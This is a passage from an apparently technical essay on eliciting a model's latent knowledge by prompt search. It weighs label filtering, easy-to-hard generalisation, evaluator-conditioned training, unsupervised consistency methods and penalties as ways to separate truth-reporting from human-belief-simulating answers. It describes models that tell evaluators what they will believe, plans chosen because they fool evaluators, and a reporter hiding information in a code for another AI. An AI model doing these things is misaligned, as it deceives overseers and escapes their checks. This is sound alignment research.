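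Misleading questions are hard to find. Dropping every question on which the labeller feels unsure may miss many of them, because people often feel sure when appearances deceive them. If this filter drops half of the ordinary questions and half of the misleading ones, the misleading share is still 10% and the human-belief prompt's lead is still 9 points. If it instead drops nine-tenths of the misleading questions, the share falls to about 2% and the lead to 2 points. Even then, with 200 labels, the human-belief prompt would score higher about three times in four.

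Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is sure that some alternative is better. For yes/no questions, this means leaving out those people are unsure about. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong. In the hotel example, the critic would only have to mention that some days have 23 hours. The reviewer might not know whether the code handles those days, but would no longer be sure of the label, so the wrong label would drop out of the set. The critic can still err by raising a groundless objection, which loses the user a label, or by missing a fault, which leaves a wrong label in the set.

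The labels don't have to be perfect. Christiano and colleagues think that if a reporter needs 10,000 training examples, training can tolerate some errors as long as the rate is well below one in 10,000. Prompt searches often use far fewer labels. Even at one error in 10,000, a set of 200 labels has a 98% chance of containing no mistakes.

But even a perfectly filtered set only produces a tie, so the user still has to rely on easy-to-hard generalisation.

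### Does easy supervision carry over to hard questions?

An encouraging early result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. In their main tests they left the model's weights alone and put eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, so the setting is close to prompt search. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and after none:

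share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

With Llama 2 70B, the share was between 70% and 100% on science, mathematics and general knowledge. For college science questions, it was 74% with US eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is.

Other work from that period was less encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that models trained on easy chess puzzles did well on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) notes that fine-tuning or prompting a model with easy tasks often fails to help with hard ones. It instead proposes training a verifier, a model that judges answers, on easy tasks and using it to supervise work on hard ones. With this method, on problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, human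 supervision on only levels 1 to 3 could beat ordinary training on all five levels.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied in more detail how training at one level of difficulty carries over to others. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of models had performed on them, divided each dataset into ten bands, and fine-tuned models on one band at a time. The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance, and some models ended up worse than without training. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated the carry-over because they mostly used human measures of difficulty, which barely match how hard the questions are for models. An "easy" set and a "hard" set could therefore overlap in difficulty for a model.

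For the ELK problem, however, human difficulty is the relevant measure, because supervision must carry over from questions people can check to questions they can't. The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on 802 easier tasks improved on harder ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, with a form of reinforcement learning doing best.

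All these researchers needed hard questions with known answers to grade their results. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort yields a reliable label. On a college physics question, a prompt that makes the model answer as a good physicist would score as well as one that makes it give its own best answer. The results therefore can't show which of the two prompts a search would find, though they do show that easy examples needn't limit a model to the level of those examples.

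In a closer test, Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, using easy statements that compare numbers, and applied it to harder material. Some of that material had a salient feature, a property that the model represents so prominently that a method may pick it up instead of truth. When the classifier was used to judge the accuracy of political statements, its verdicts matched their political leaning better than their accuracy. Yet the same approach did best at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones when the rival methods' unlabelled training examples were nearly all safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, it scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, and no rival exceeded 75%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was only 67%. Easy labels seem to help in some cases and fail in others, and a user who can't check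 the hard answers won't know which case applies.

### Adding cases whose truth came out later

To break the tie in favour of the truth, the labelled set needs disagreement cases with true labels. People can't supply those labels from first impressions, but they may learn the truth later or with extra work. For example, the hotel's accounts in April may show that the code undercharged guests in March. A developer can also plant a fault in a program and label the program correctly even if reviewers miss the fault.

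Suppose misleading questions with false labels make up a share b of the set, and misleading questions with verified labels make up a share v. The human-belief prompt's lead is then

0.90(b − v)

If b is zero and v is 10%, or 20 questions in 200, the truth-reporting prompt is 9 points ahead. If b is 10% and v is 5%, the human-belief prompt still leads by 4.5 points. For the truth-reporting prompt to win, the verified cases have to outnumber the mistakes nobody has found, or count for more in the score.

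A user can also keep the verified cases out of the search and use them as a test. On ten such cases, the truth-reporting prompt would give 9.5 true answers on average and the human-belief prompt 0.5, so even a few cases are enough to tell these two prompts apart.

A case doesn't help if the model couldn't have worked out the answer from the information it had, because its own best answer is then wrong too. If a case is old and well known, newspaper reports of the outcome may be in the model's training data, but informed people now believe the truth as well, so a human-belief prompt may pass the test.

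Even ideal cases rule out only a prompt that reports the original labeller's beliefs. Let h₂(x) be the answer the better-informed checker would give. The label on every verified question is what the checker found, so a prompt that makes the model answer h₂(x) scores as well as one that makes it answer t(x). Similarly, the reporter that simulates an observer checking all hundred weaknesses in the vault's camera scores as well as the direct translator. It goes wrong in training only when the predictor misses the tampering, and the direct translator goes wrong in those cases too.

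The new prompt would still be an improvement. In the running example, 40% of the later questions mislead an ordinary reviewer. Suppose the checker's methods would expose three-quarters of these, leaving 10% that mislead the checker as well. The prompt that reports the checker's belief gives true answers on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

of the questions, compared with 0.59 for the prompt that reports the original reviewer's belief and 0.95 for the truth-reporting prompt. Waiting longer may not close the rest of the gap. A fault that no test exposes and no guest complains about never enters the verified set.

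### Giving the labellers AI help

AI systems could help the checker by looking for unusual cases, running experiments or explaining unfamiliar ideas. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to train such helpers, most of which break a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. They assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods work and that the helpers honestly describe what they find.

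They then take the best understanding people could reach with this help and suppose the model still knows something beyond it. Let h\*(x) be the answer a person with that understanding would give. Every label comes from people, with or without help, so no label can reflect knowledge beyond that understanding. A prompt that makes the model answer h\*(x) therefore fits the labels at least as well as the truth-reporting prompt. If t(x) and h\*(x) differ on some later question, no label could have revealed the difference, because the labeller would have needed to know something that, by assumption, people can't find out.

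Christiano and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. Training a network keeps whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it, while science proceeds by changes that people understand. So a helper that could teach people everything the vault's predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little computation.

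The argument describes a situation in which labels can't separate the prompts. It doesn't show that the situation is common, or that a search would choose the wrong prompt even when it arises. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they worry that a method relying on people keeping up with AI could fail soon after AI overtakes them, with little warning and little time to develop another. That is a good reason to want a stronger guarantee for very capable systems, but it is little evidence of how well a prompt for reviewing hotel software will work.

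A frozen model may also have trouble producing h\*(x). It would have to work out nearly everything it could about the question, then leave out exactly what the best-informed people would miss. GPT-5.4 could not convincingly answer like a primary-school pupil, so few prompts may make a model do this. This evidence is indirect, and a more capable model might manage it.

### When is a very good evaluator good enough?

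Suppose AI help leaves only 1% of the later questions misleading. Prompts that report the beliefs of better and better evaluators would then compare as follows.

| Whose answer the model gives | Later questions that mislead this person | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 40% | 59% |
| Better-informed checker | 10% | 86% |
| Evaluator with AI help | 1% | 94.1% |
| The model's own best answer | – | 95% |

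The prompt that simulates the assisted evaluator scores less than one percentage point below the truth-reporting prompt. If a missed fault costs the hotel a small refund, hardly anyone would notice the difference.

The remaining errors matter much more if another system selects for them. The vault's AI searches for plans whose results people will approve. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would fool even the assisted evaluator, and such plans look better than honest ones. A search over 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a search over 10,000 is almost certain to. The system would then choose one of these plans, even though the evaluator judges 99.9% of all plans correctly.

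A simulated evaluator is therefore good enough when the questions don't depend on what would fool it and the user can tolerate an occasional mistake. But it is a poor safeguard when another system is searching for answers or actions that the evaluator will approve.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

The earlier experiment with one-digit additions used Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which Harris and colleagues published in August 2026. With this method, the developer still uses flawed feedback but describes the evaluator to the model during training, so that the developer can later describe a better evaluator.

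For the additions, the description was a "suggestibility level" given as a percentage. Telling a user that a wrong sum was right earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, rising with the percentage, while pointing out the mistake always earned 1. Both responses therefore earned 1 point on average. Without the percentages, correcting the user had no clear advantage, and training barely changed how often the model wrongly agreed.

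When the developers set the level to zero, models trained with the percentages wrongly agreed less than half as often as models trained without them. Accuracy was 73.8% with the percentages and 51.5% without. Shuffling the percentages removed the benefit, so the extra text alone doesn't explain it.

The reward scheme limits what this experiment can show. Correcting the user was the better choice whenever wrong agreement earned less than 1 point, so about half of the training already rewarded the honest answer. The model had not seen a level of zero before, but it had already been rewarded for the behaviour needed there. But on questions that mislead every available evaluator, no training reward would favour the true answer.

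In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues asked a model for a kind of response that its training examples did not contain. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses to political prompts, each written from one of four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a description of the viewpoint attached. They then asked for responses that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator. An automated grader compared the model's two responses for each of 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, and rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed. Without the descriptions in training, the figure was 49.8%.

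The original model, given the same instruction to be unbiased but without this training, scored 82.0%, though it refused more often. The descriptions therefore prevented a little under half of the harm from the slanted examples. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote those examples, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Harris and colleagues also discuss the objection that a model may treat the description as a clue to which real people are judging it. Given the description "an ideal evaluator," the model might then produce the answers of the best real evaluators. The researchers expect the model to take the description at face value to some extent, but are uncertain. They claim only that it is easier for developers to describe their feedback accurately than to perfect it, not that they have solved the problem of flawed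 feedback.

### What would a prompt-search version have to assume?

Evaluation-Conditioned Training changes the model's weights, but the same idea could be used in a prompt search. Each question xᵢ would come with a note eᵢ about the labeller, and the search would score a prompt p by how well the answer M(p, eᵢ, xᵢ) matches the label yᵢ. For example, the note for one hotel question might be "a reviewer with ten minutes and no test suite", and for another, "an auditor with a year of bookings". After the search, the user would keep the highest-scoring prompt and replace the note with a description of an ideal evaluator.

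The frozen model would already need the ability to adjust its answers to the person described, because the search can do little to teach it. Experiments with simulated pupils and survey respondents suggest that models do this imperfectly. The labels would also have to come from people who differ noticeably in reliability, and the notes would have to describe those people accurately. A user who has never thought about clock changes can't warn the model that reviewers overlook them, though the model might infer this from the mention of ten minutes and no test suite.

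As with the superhuman expert, the model would also have to interpret "an ideal evaluator" as someone who knows everything the model knows. The search can't test whether it does, because no such evaluator has supplied a label.

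## Do objectives that use no labels escape the problem?

Labels can't contain more than the labellers know. A search could instead ignore labels and rank prompts by how consistent the model's answers are with one another. True statements never contradict one another, but a mixture of truths and errors often contains contradictions. Because this score doesn't depend on a labeller, a prompt gains nothing by predicting what a labeller would say. Researchers use the term unsupervised elicitation for drawing answers from a model by criteria such as consistency, without external labels.

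### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned consistency into a formula. They used it to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, but it can also score a prompt. For each question i, the user writes a statement and its negation. Under prompt p, the model assigns the statement a probability r⁺ᵢ of being true and the negation a probability r⁻ᵢ. The contrast-consistency loss is

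L(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( [r⁺ᵢ − (1 − r⁻ᵢ)]² + min(r⁺ᵢ, r⁻ᵢ)² )

and the search keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A prompt could achieve that by leaving the model undecided about everything, with both probabilities at one half. The second term penalises this, because it is small only if the model firmly rejects at least one of the two statements.

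The reviewer of the hotel code believes the code is right, so would also deny that it is wrong. Four hypothetical prompts would then score as follows.

| Prompt | "The code counts every stay correctly" | "The code miscounts some stays" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-reporting | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Human-belief | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Agrees with everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.71 |

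The loss rules out the last two prompts but can't distinguish between the first two. It depends only on whether the answers are consistent and confident, and a person's beliefs can be consistent and still wrong.

The second term favours confidence, so it can even give the human-belief prompt a lower loss than the truth-reporting prompt when people feel sure about a mistake. Suppose the model is only 80% sure that the code is faulty, but expects the reviewer to be 95% sure that it is fine. The truth-reporting prompt then has a loss of 0.04, while the human-belief prompt has a loss of 0.0025.

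Some prompts have a low loss but produce answers that match nobody's beliefs. If a prompt makes the model swap the words "true" and "false", the loss doesn't change. Burns and colleagues did not settle which answer means "true" and, in their tests, counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They note that conjunctions could settle it in principle. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so if the model's answers make conjunctions true more often than their parts, the words are swapped.

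Another prompt might make the model call a statement true whenever it ends in "Yes". To stop a probe from learning this rule, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and did the same for the "No" versions. A prompt search would need a similar correction to the model's output scores.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, gave 67.2%. A classifier trained on true labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, though, so the drop may have come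 from the unusual format rather than from imitating errors.

These results show that a probe can find something close to truth without labels. But people already knew the answers to the test questions, so we can't tell whether the probe found the model's own view or that of a well-informed person.

### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns acknowledges that the search may find human belief, but argues that choosing among the candidates should take little extra information. Most features of a text, such as its length or tone, don't behave like truth when someone negates a statement. A model may consistently represent only a few features that do, such as whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it. Burns expects that one to three bits of information would usually be enough to pick the right one, since each bit halves the number of candidates. Even needing ten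 bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not weaken the argument much.

If only two candidates remain, a single question on which they disagree could separate them, provided the answer is known. Burns also suggests separating them without labels, by using questions that no person can answer. On these questions, human belief should be close to 50/50, while the model's own answer should be confident if the model has the information.

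On a question where people are undecided, the contrast-consistency loss would be 0.25 for the human-belief prompt and 0.0025 for the truth-reporting prompt. Suppose that 40% of the questions mislead people as the hotel code does, and that on these questions the model is 80% sure of the truth and people are 95% sure of the opposite. The truth-reporting prompt would still have the lower average loss if people were undecided on more than about 6% of the questions.

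This is an advantage over human labels, but it depends on the model representing people's uncertainty. A human-belief prompt might instead make the model confidently give the guess a person would make if pressed. The method also fails if people feel sure about every question in the set, as the hotel reviewer does about the code.

Burns's argument relies on there being few candidates, so it is weaker for prompts than for probes. He expects a model to have little reason to track what a particular person, such as Bill Gates, would think of a statement unless prompted to do so. A probe reads what the model represents under a fixed prompt, whereas a prompt search can try prompts that elicit the opinion of Bill Gates, a hotel reviewer or anyone else the model can imitate. Each of these prompts may produce consistent and confident answers, so the search may have many more truth-like candidates to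 choose from.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) points out that many prominent features other than truth can pass a simple consistency test. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), also requires the model to be able to predict each label from all the others. ICM searches over sets of labels, but a set of labelled questions placed before a new question is a few-shot prompt, so choosing the labels also means choosing a prompt.

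Let D be a set of questions xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ. Its mutual predictability is

R(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples in D)

where P is the probability the model assigns. The full score is

U(D) = αR(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. Two solutions to the same maths problem contradict each other, for example, if both have the label "true" but their final answers differ. Without this check, a set in which every label is the same can score well, because such labels are easy to predict.

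Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. It gives random labels to a few questions, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks a question, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it compares the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
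4. It accepts the new set if U has risen. If U has fallen, it sometimes accepts the set anyway, but less often for large falls and less often as the search goes on. This helps it to escape from a bad start.

Whether mutual predictability favours the truth depends on what the model can predict. Suppose 40 of 100 code reviews are misleading, and the model can predict each label from the rest with a probability of 95% if all the labels are true, and equally well if they all match the reviewers' beliefs. Both sets then have a mutual predictability of 100 × log 0.95, or about −5.1. If half of the misleading reviews have true labels and half have the reviewers' labels, the model may have no basis for predicting those 40 labels and give each a probability of 50%. This mixed set scores about −30.8.

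A search against mistaken human labels can move from truth to human belief in steps that each raise the score. Here, the mixtures in between score worse than either end, so a search that starts near one end has some protection against moving to the other. A small change would also break the tie between the two ends. If the model could predict reviewers' beliefs with 96% probability instead of 95%, the set of labels matching those beliefs would score about −4.1, higher than the true labels.

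### How well does ICM work?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on solutions to maths problems from GSM8K. On both, models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as those trained on true labels. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging, because a method that favoured popular belief should do badly there. ICM could still be favouring the beliefs of well-informed people, though, since that would also lead to good results on TruthfulQA.

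On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, ICM did better than training on labels from individual crowd workers. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of four people, so ICM was better at predicting typical human judgement, which is not evidence that it avoids human belief.

The best evidence that ICM can go beyond what labellers know comes from a task in which the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while prompting a model with ICM's labels gave 80% accuracy, the same as with the true labels. The true labels came from the bloggers' profiles, not from anyone's opinion of the text. But people who are right only 60% of the time may have no firm shared belief for ICM to find, whereas the hotel reviewers all make the same error confidently.

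Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. For ICM to elicit the model's own view of the fault in the hotel code, that view would therefore have to be at least as salient to the model as a reviewer's.

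### Building a prompt from the model's own answers

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that much simpler methods do nearly as well. They studied bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which builds a prompt from the model's own answers. They first asked the model a batch of questions without examples. They then used some of its answers, with equal numbers of "true" and "false", as worked examples for a second batch. Finally, they used the answers to that batch as examples for new questions. Their main version used eight examples in the second round and 128 in the last.

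Even examples with random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach the model which answers are right, but the examples still show it the task and the form of the answer. Combining bootstrapping with a check for contradictions recovered between 83% and 100% of the gap.

These high figures partly reflect easy tests. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on true labels gained roughly 10 points, while the label-free methods gained much less or nothing. Training on more true labels probably teaches the model something new, which making its existing answers consistent cannot do.

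Shrivastava and colleagues also cast some doubt on the ICM results. With the published code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 examples. Wen's team confirmed that the settings matched the original paper's, and other researchers reported similar problems. In the blog-post task, the model was already right about 75% of the time when asked directly, compared with about 65% in the original paper, so ICM had less hidden ability to draw out.

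The check for contradictions in TruthfulQA had a more serious flaw, because it used the true labels. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, the proposed answers included London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The dataset marks all four as false, and the check required all four to have the same label, so labelling one correctly would make the other three correct too. Wen and colleagues found that removing the check made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the leak probably doesn't explain all of ICM's success.

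Bootstrapping can reinforce people's mistakes when those mistakes are widespread. Suppose again that the model treats its examples as written either by people who state the facts or by people who state what reviewers believe. Each misleading question with the reviewers' answer multiplies the odds of the second kind of writer by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each with the true answer divides them by 19. If three of eight examples are misleading, and the model first gives the reviewers' answer to two of them and the true answer to the third, even odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the second kind. The next round will then repeat the reviewers' mistakes more often than the first did. If the model had answered two of the three correctly, the next round would have moved towards the truth.

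Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. They also see no strong reason to expect these methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends bootstrapping from yes/no questions to free-form answers. The procedure starts with a direct answer to each of N questions, then repeatedly rewrites each answer using the other N − 1 as worked examples. The essay argues that this amounts to sampling sets of answers according to their mutual predictability. The procedure made models less inclined to put acceptability ahead of evidence, but gains on one measure of truth-seeking seldom carried over to others. None of the training methods the essay compared across measures improved accuracy on forecasting questions, which are settled by later events.

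### Where does the information come from?

If no one supplies labels, something else must favour the right answers. In Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, the explanation is that the signal is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", meaning the probabilities a model learned from its training text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

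log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each aᵢ is the answer to one question. This is the log probability of giving all the answers together. ICM's score is a close relative, but it predicts each answer from all the others and not just from those before it.

Coherence therefore plays the same role as the log prior over prompts, but applies to whole sets of answers. Qiu and colleagues study a family of regularisers that penalise answers a prior makes improbable. They prove that, within this family, the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available.

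The theorem doesn't settle the matter for ELK, because it defines accuracy as agreement with answers from that same process. If the process gives true answers, coherence helps to find the truth, but if it gives the answers people write, the guarantee covers only agreement with people. Language models learn from human text, which contains both kinds of answer, and the theorem can't show which kind a model will treat as more coherent.

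The essay on truth-seeking gives the example of a chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. If asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, the chatbot might say no because that matches everything else it has read. This answer would fit well with its other answers, even if it could have worked out from astronomical records that heliocentrism explains the observations better.

### When truth is not the most salient feature

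A dataset can contain a salient feature other than truth, such as whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that contrast-consistent search could pick up that feature. Canavan and colleagues extended the test to more methods and more realistic data, using Llama 3.1 8B without chat training.

In one experiment, each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. The researchers added one of three features to a solution chosen at random:

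- For sycophancy, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution.
- For punctuation, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- For tense, the solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

None of these features was related to correctness. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points and tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most salient feature.

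The professor's opinion is also the closest of the three to human belief. Like the hints in the earlier experiments, it appeared in the prompt. No label rewarded agreement this time, but most methods still moved towards the professor's answer.

The second experiment used LIAR, a set of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the accuracy, as they should. When the prompt clearly asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning better.

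A third experiment asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit. Most methods' answers matched the comments' toxicity at least as well. The exceptions differed between the two datasets:

| Method | What it searches for | Labels used | Avoided political leaning? | Avoided toxicity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped few-shot | A prompt | None | No | Yes |
| Contrast-consistent search | A probe | None | No | No |
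| The same with easy labels added | A probe | Easy questions only | No | No |
| Ensembles of random probes | Many probes | None, or easy questions only | No | No |
| Ensembles of principal-component probes | Many probes | None, or easy questions only | Yes | No |

Only the first row is a form of prompting, so most of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to prompt search. Bootstrapped prompting avoided one distracting feature but not the other, so users have little reason to rely on it with a new dataset. The researchers did not test any method that changes a model's weights.

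They also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should have been confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were often about as confident on both. In their forum account of the experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, which is a coherent rule for sorting the opinions but has nothing to do with truth.

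These experiments don't show that human belief is usually more salient than truth. Political leaning and toxicity are not human beliefs about the answer, and no experiment planted a mistake that people share. Truth may also be more salient in larger models. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than true labels with Llama 3.1 8B but about as well with the 70-billion-parameter version. But a larger model may also represent people's beliefs more clearly, so size alone doesn't necessarily make truth more salient than belief.

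### Combining many answers, or adding easy labels

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, a search might do better by finding several features and combining them. Canavan and colleagues did this with ensembles of 128 or 256 probes. Some were random, and others used principal components, the directions in which the model's activations vary most between the two versions of a statement.

In one version of the ensemble, each probe in turn labelled the training data. If the probe agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, the researchers added its scores to the ensemble. Otherwise, they reversed the sign of the scores before adding them. In another version, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. The principal-component ensembles avoided political leaning in the LIAR experiment but did not avoid toxicity in the other experiment.

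A prompt search could combine the answers from many prompts in the same way, though Canavan and colleagues did not try this. If most of the prompts were human-belief prompts, a vote would return human belief. Weighting the prompts by accuracy on easy questions wouldn't help, because both kinds do well on those.

Canavan and colleagues also combined the contrast-consistency loss on hard questions with ordinary training on easy ones. For a prompt search, the combined score would be

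J(p) − λL(p)

where J(p) is agreement with the easy labels and λ is the weight on consistency. The labels would exclude a prompt that swaps "true" and "false", since it would get nearly all the easy questions wrong. The consistency term would exclude prompts that do well on easy questions and contradict themselves on hard ones. But if the truth-reporting and human-belief prompts both agree with 95% of the easy labels and have the same loss on the hard questions, they tie for every value of λ. The combined probe likewise avoided neither political leaning nor toxicity, even though its easy labels were correct.

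Without human labels, the human-belief prompt loses the 0.90b lead it gains from predictable mistakes. It can still win if human belief is the most salient coherent set of answers, and the search may then give no sign that anything is wrong. Canavan and colleagues call these silent failures. People are most likely to use label-free methods when they have no true answers to check the results against, and a low contrast-consistency loss doesn't distinguish answers that follow the facts from answers that follow a political leaning or a hotel reviewer's beliefs.

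## Can a penalty, or a look inside the model, rule out the human-belief prompt?

Correct labels can leave the human-belief prompt tied with the truth-reporting one, and so can a check for consistency. A regulariser might break the tie by changing the score to

J(p) − λR(p)

where R(p) should be larger for the human-belief prompt and λ sets how much it counts. When both prompts match 95% of the labels, even a tiny λ decides the result, so everything depends on the choice of R.

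Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty of this kind to add to the reporter's training. They thought it would have to use information beyond the reporter's answers. They found a counterexample to every penalty they considered, though they regard some of the counterexamples as not fully conclusive.

### Penalising length and computation

A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator only has to specify which parts of the predictor correspond to each human concept. But the translation can keep growing as the predictor gets larger, while the model of the person stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents a room in terms of low-level physics. To report how many people are in the room, a translator would have to work up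 from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects, which could take a longer description than the model of the person.

In prompt search, the natural measure of complexity is the length of the prompt. The case for penalising length is weaker here than in the vault example, because the frozen model already contains whatever understanding of people it has. The prompt "Answer as the reviewer would" uses that understanding in five words. A truth-reporting prompt could be longer if the model needs instructions for putting unfamiliar information into human terms.

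Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computation. A reporter that simulates a person must work through the person's reasoning for every question, while a translator may be able to reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The penalty fails if the person's reasoning on the training questions is easy to reproduce, because simulation then still takes little computation, while translation takes more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether trainers could find questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

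A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads or writes, so a prompt affects the total mainly through its own length and the length of the reasoning it leads the model to write. Penalising long reasoning could favour the human-belief prompt. The model may need 300 words to find the fault in the hotel code, because it has to trace a stay across the night when the clocks change. It may predict that a reviewer will approve the code just by noticing that the code is tidy and works in June.

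### Penalising reliance on what the person sees

In the vault, the person sees only the footage, which the predictor computes last. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, but the translator can use facts about the diamond that the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, so that reading later activations brings a larger penalty.

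In their counterexample, a skilled robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, it is certain that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. Suppose a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter can answer before the translator, and it is wrong if the robber goes ahead.

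The user of a prompt search could remove from each question anything that influences the labeller, such as the author's assurance that the code works. This would defeat a prompt that only makes the model copy stated opinions, as in the experiments with hints and with a professor's answer. But the hotel reviewer's mistake isn't stated in the question. The reviewer and the model read the same code, so the user can't remove what misleads the reviewer without removing what the model needs. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 contest proposals, raises a similar objection to masking parts of the input: a human simulator can still make its best guess at the person's answer from whatever remains.

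### Rewarding varied answers

Another group of proposals in the contest started from two scenes with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one, and a hacked camera hides its theft in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer about both scenes, while the direct translator gives different answers. Trainers might therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

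But a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number a program uses to generate random choices. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses an unrelated detail of the state to pick one. If a person would see a one-in-ten chance that the diamond is gone, the reporter answers "gone" in about a tenth of such scenes, whether or not the diamond is gone. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond.

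A prompt can have the same effect by using irrelevant details of the question. For example, when a reviewer would be unsure about a program, the prompt might make the model reject it if it has an even number of lines. A reward for variety can even favour such answers over true ones. Suppose a tenth of the programs that look fine to a reviewer are faulty. Correct yes-or-no answers about these programs have an entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for coin flips.

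The Center awarded prizes for a more demanding proposal, which was to reward answers that help a second AI with another task, such as predicting what will happen next. Random answers wouldn't help with that. But a reporter could use a code that the second AI learns to read, hiding useful information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Yes-or-no questions remove the choice of words, but the answers could still carry a code.

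### Comparing answers to related questions

Christiano and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious patterns across inputs. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case may be a human simulator.

This is easy to try with prompts. A user could add a record of a failed test from March to one of two copies of the hotel code. The record makes the fault easier to notice without changing the code. Under the human-belief prompt, the model's answer should change from yes to no, while under the truth-reporting prompt it should be no both times.

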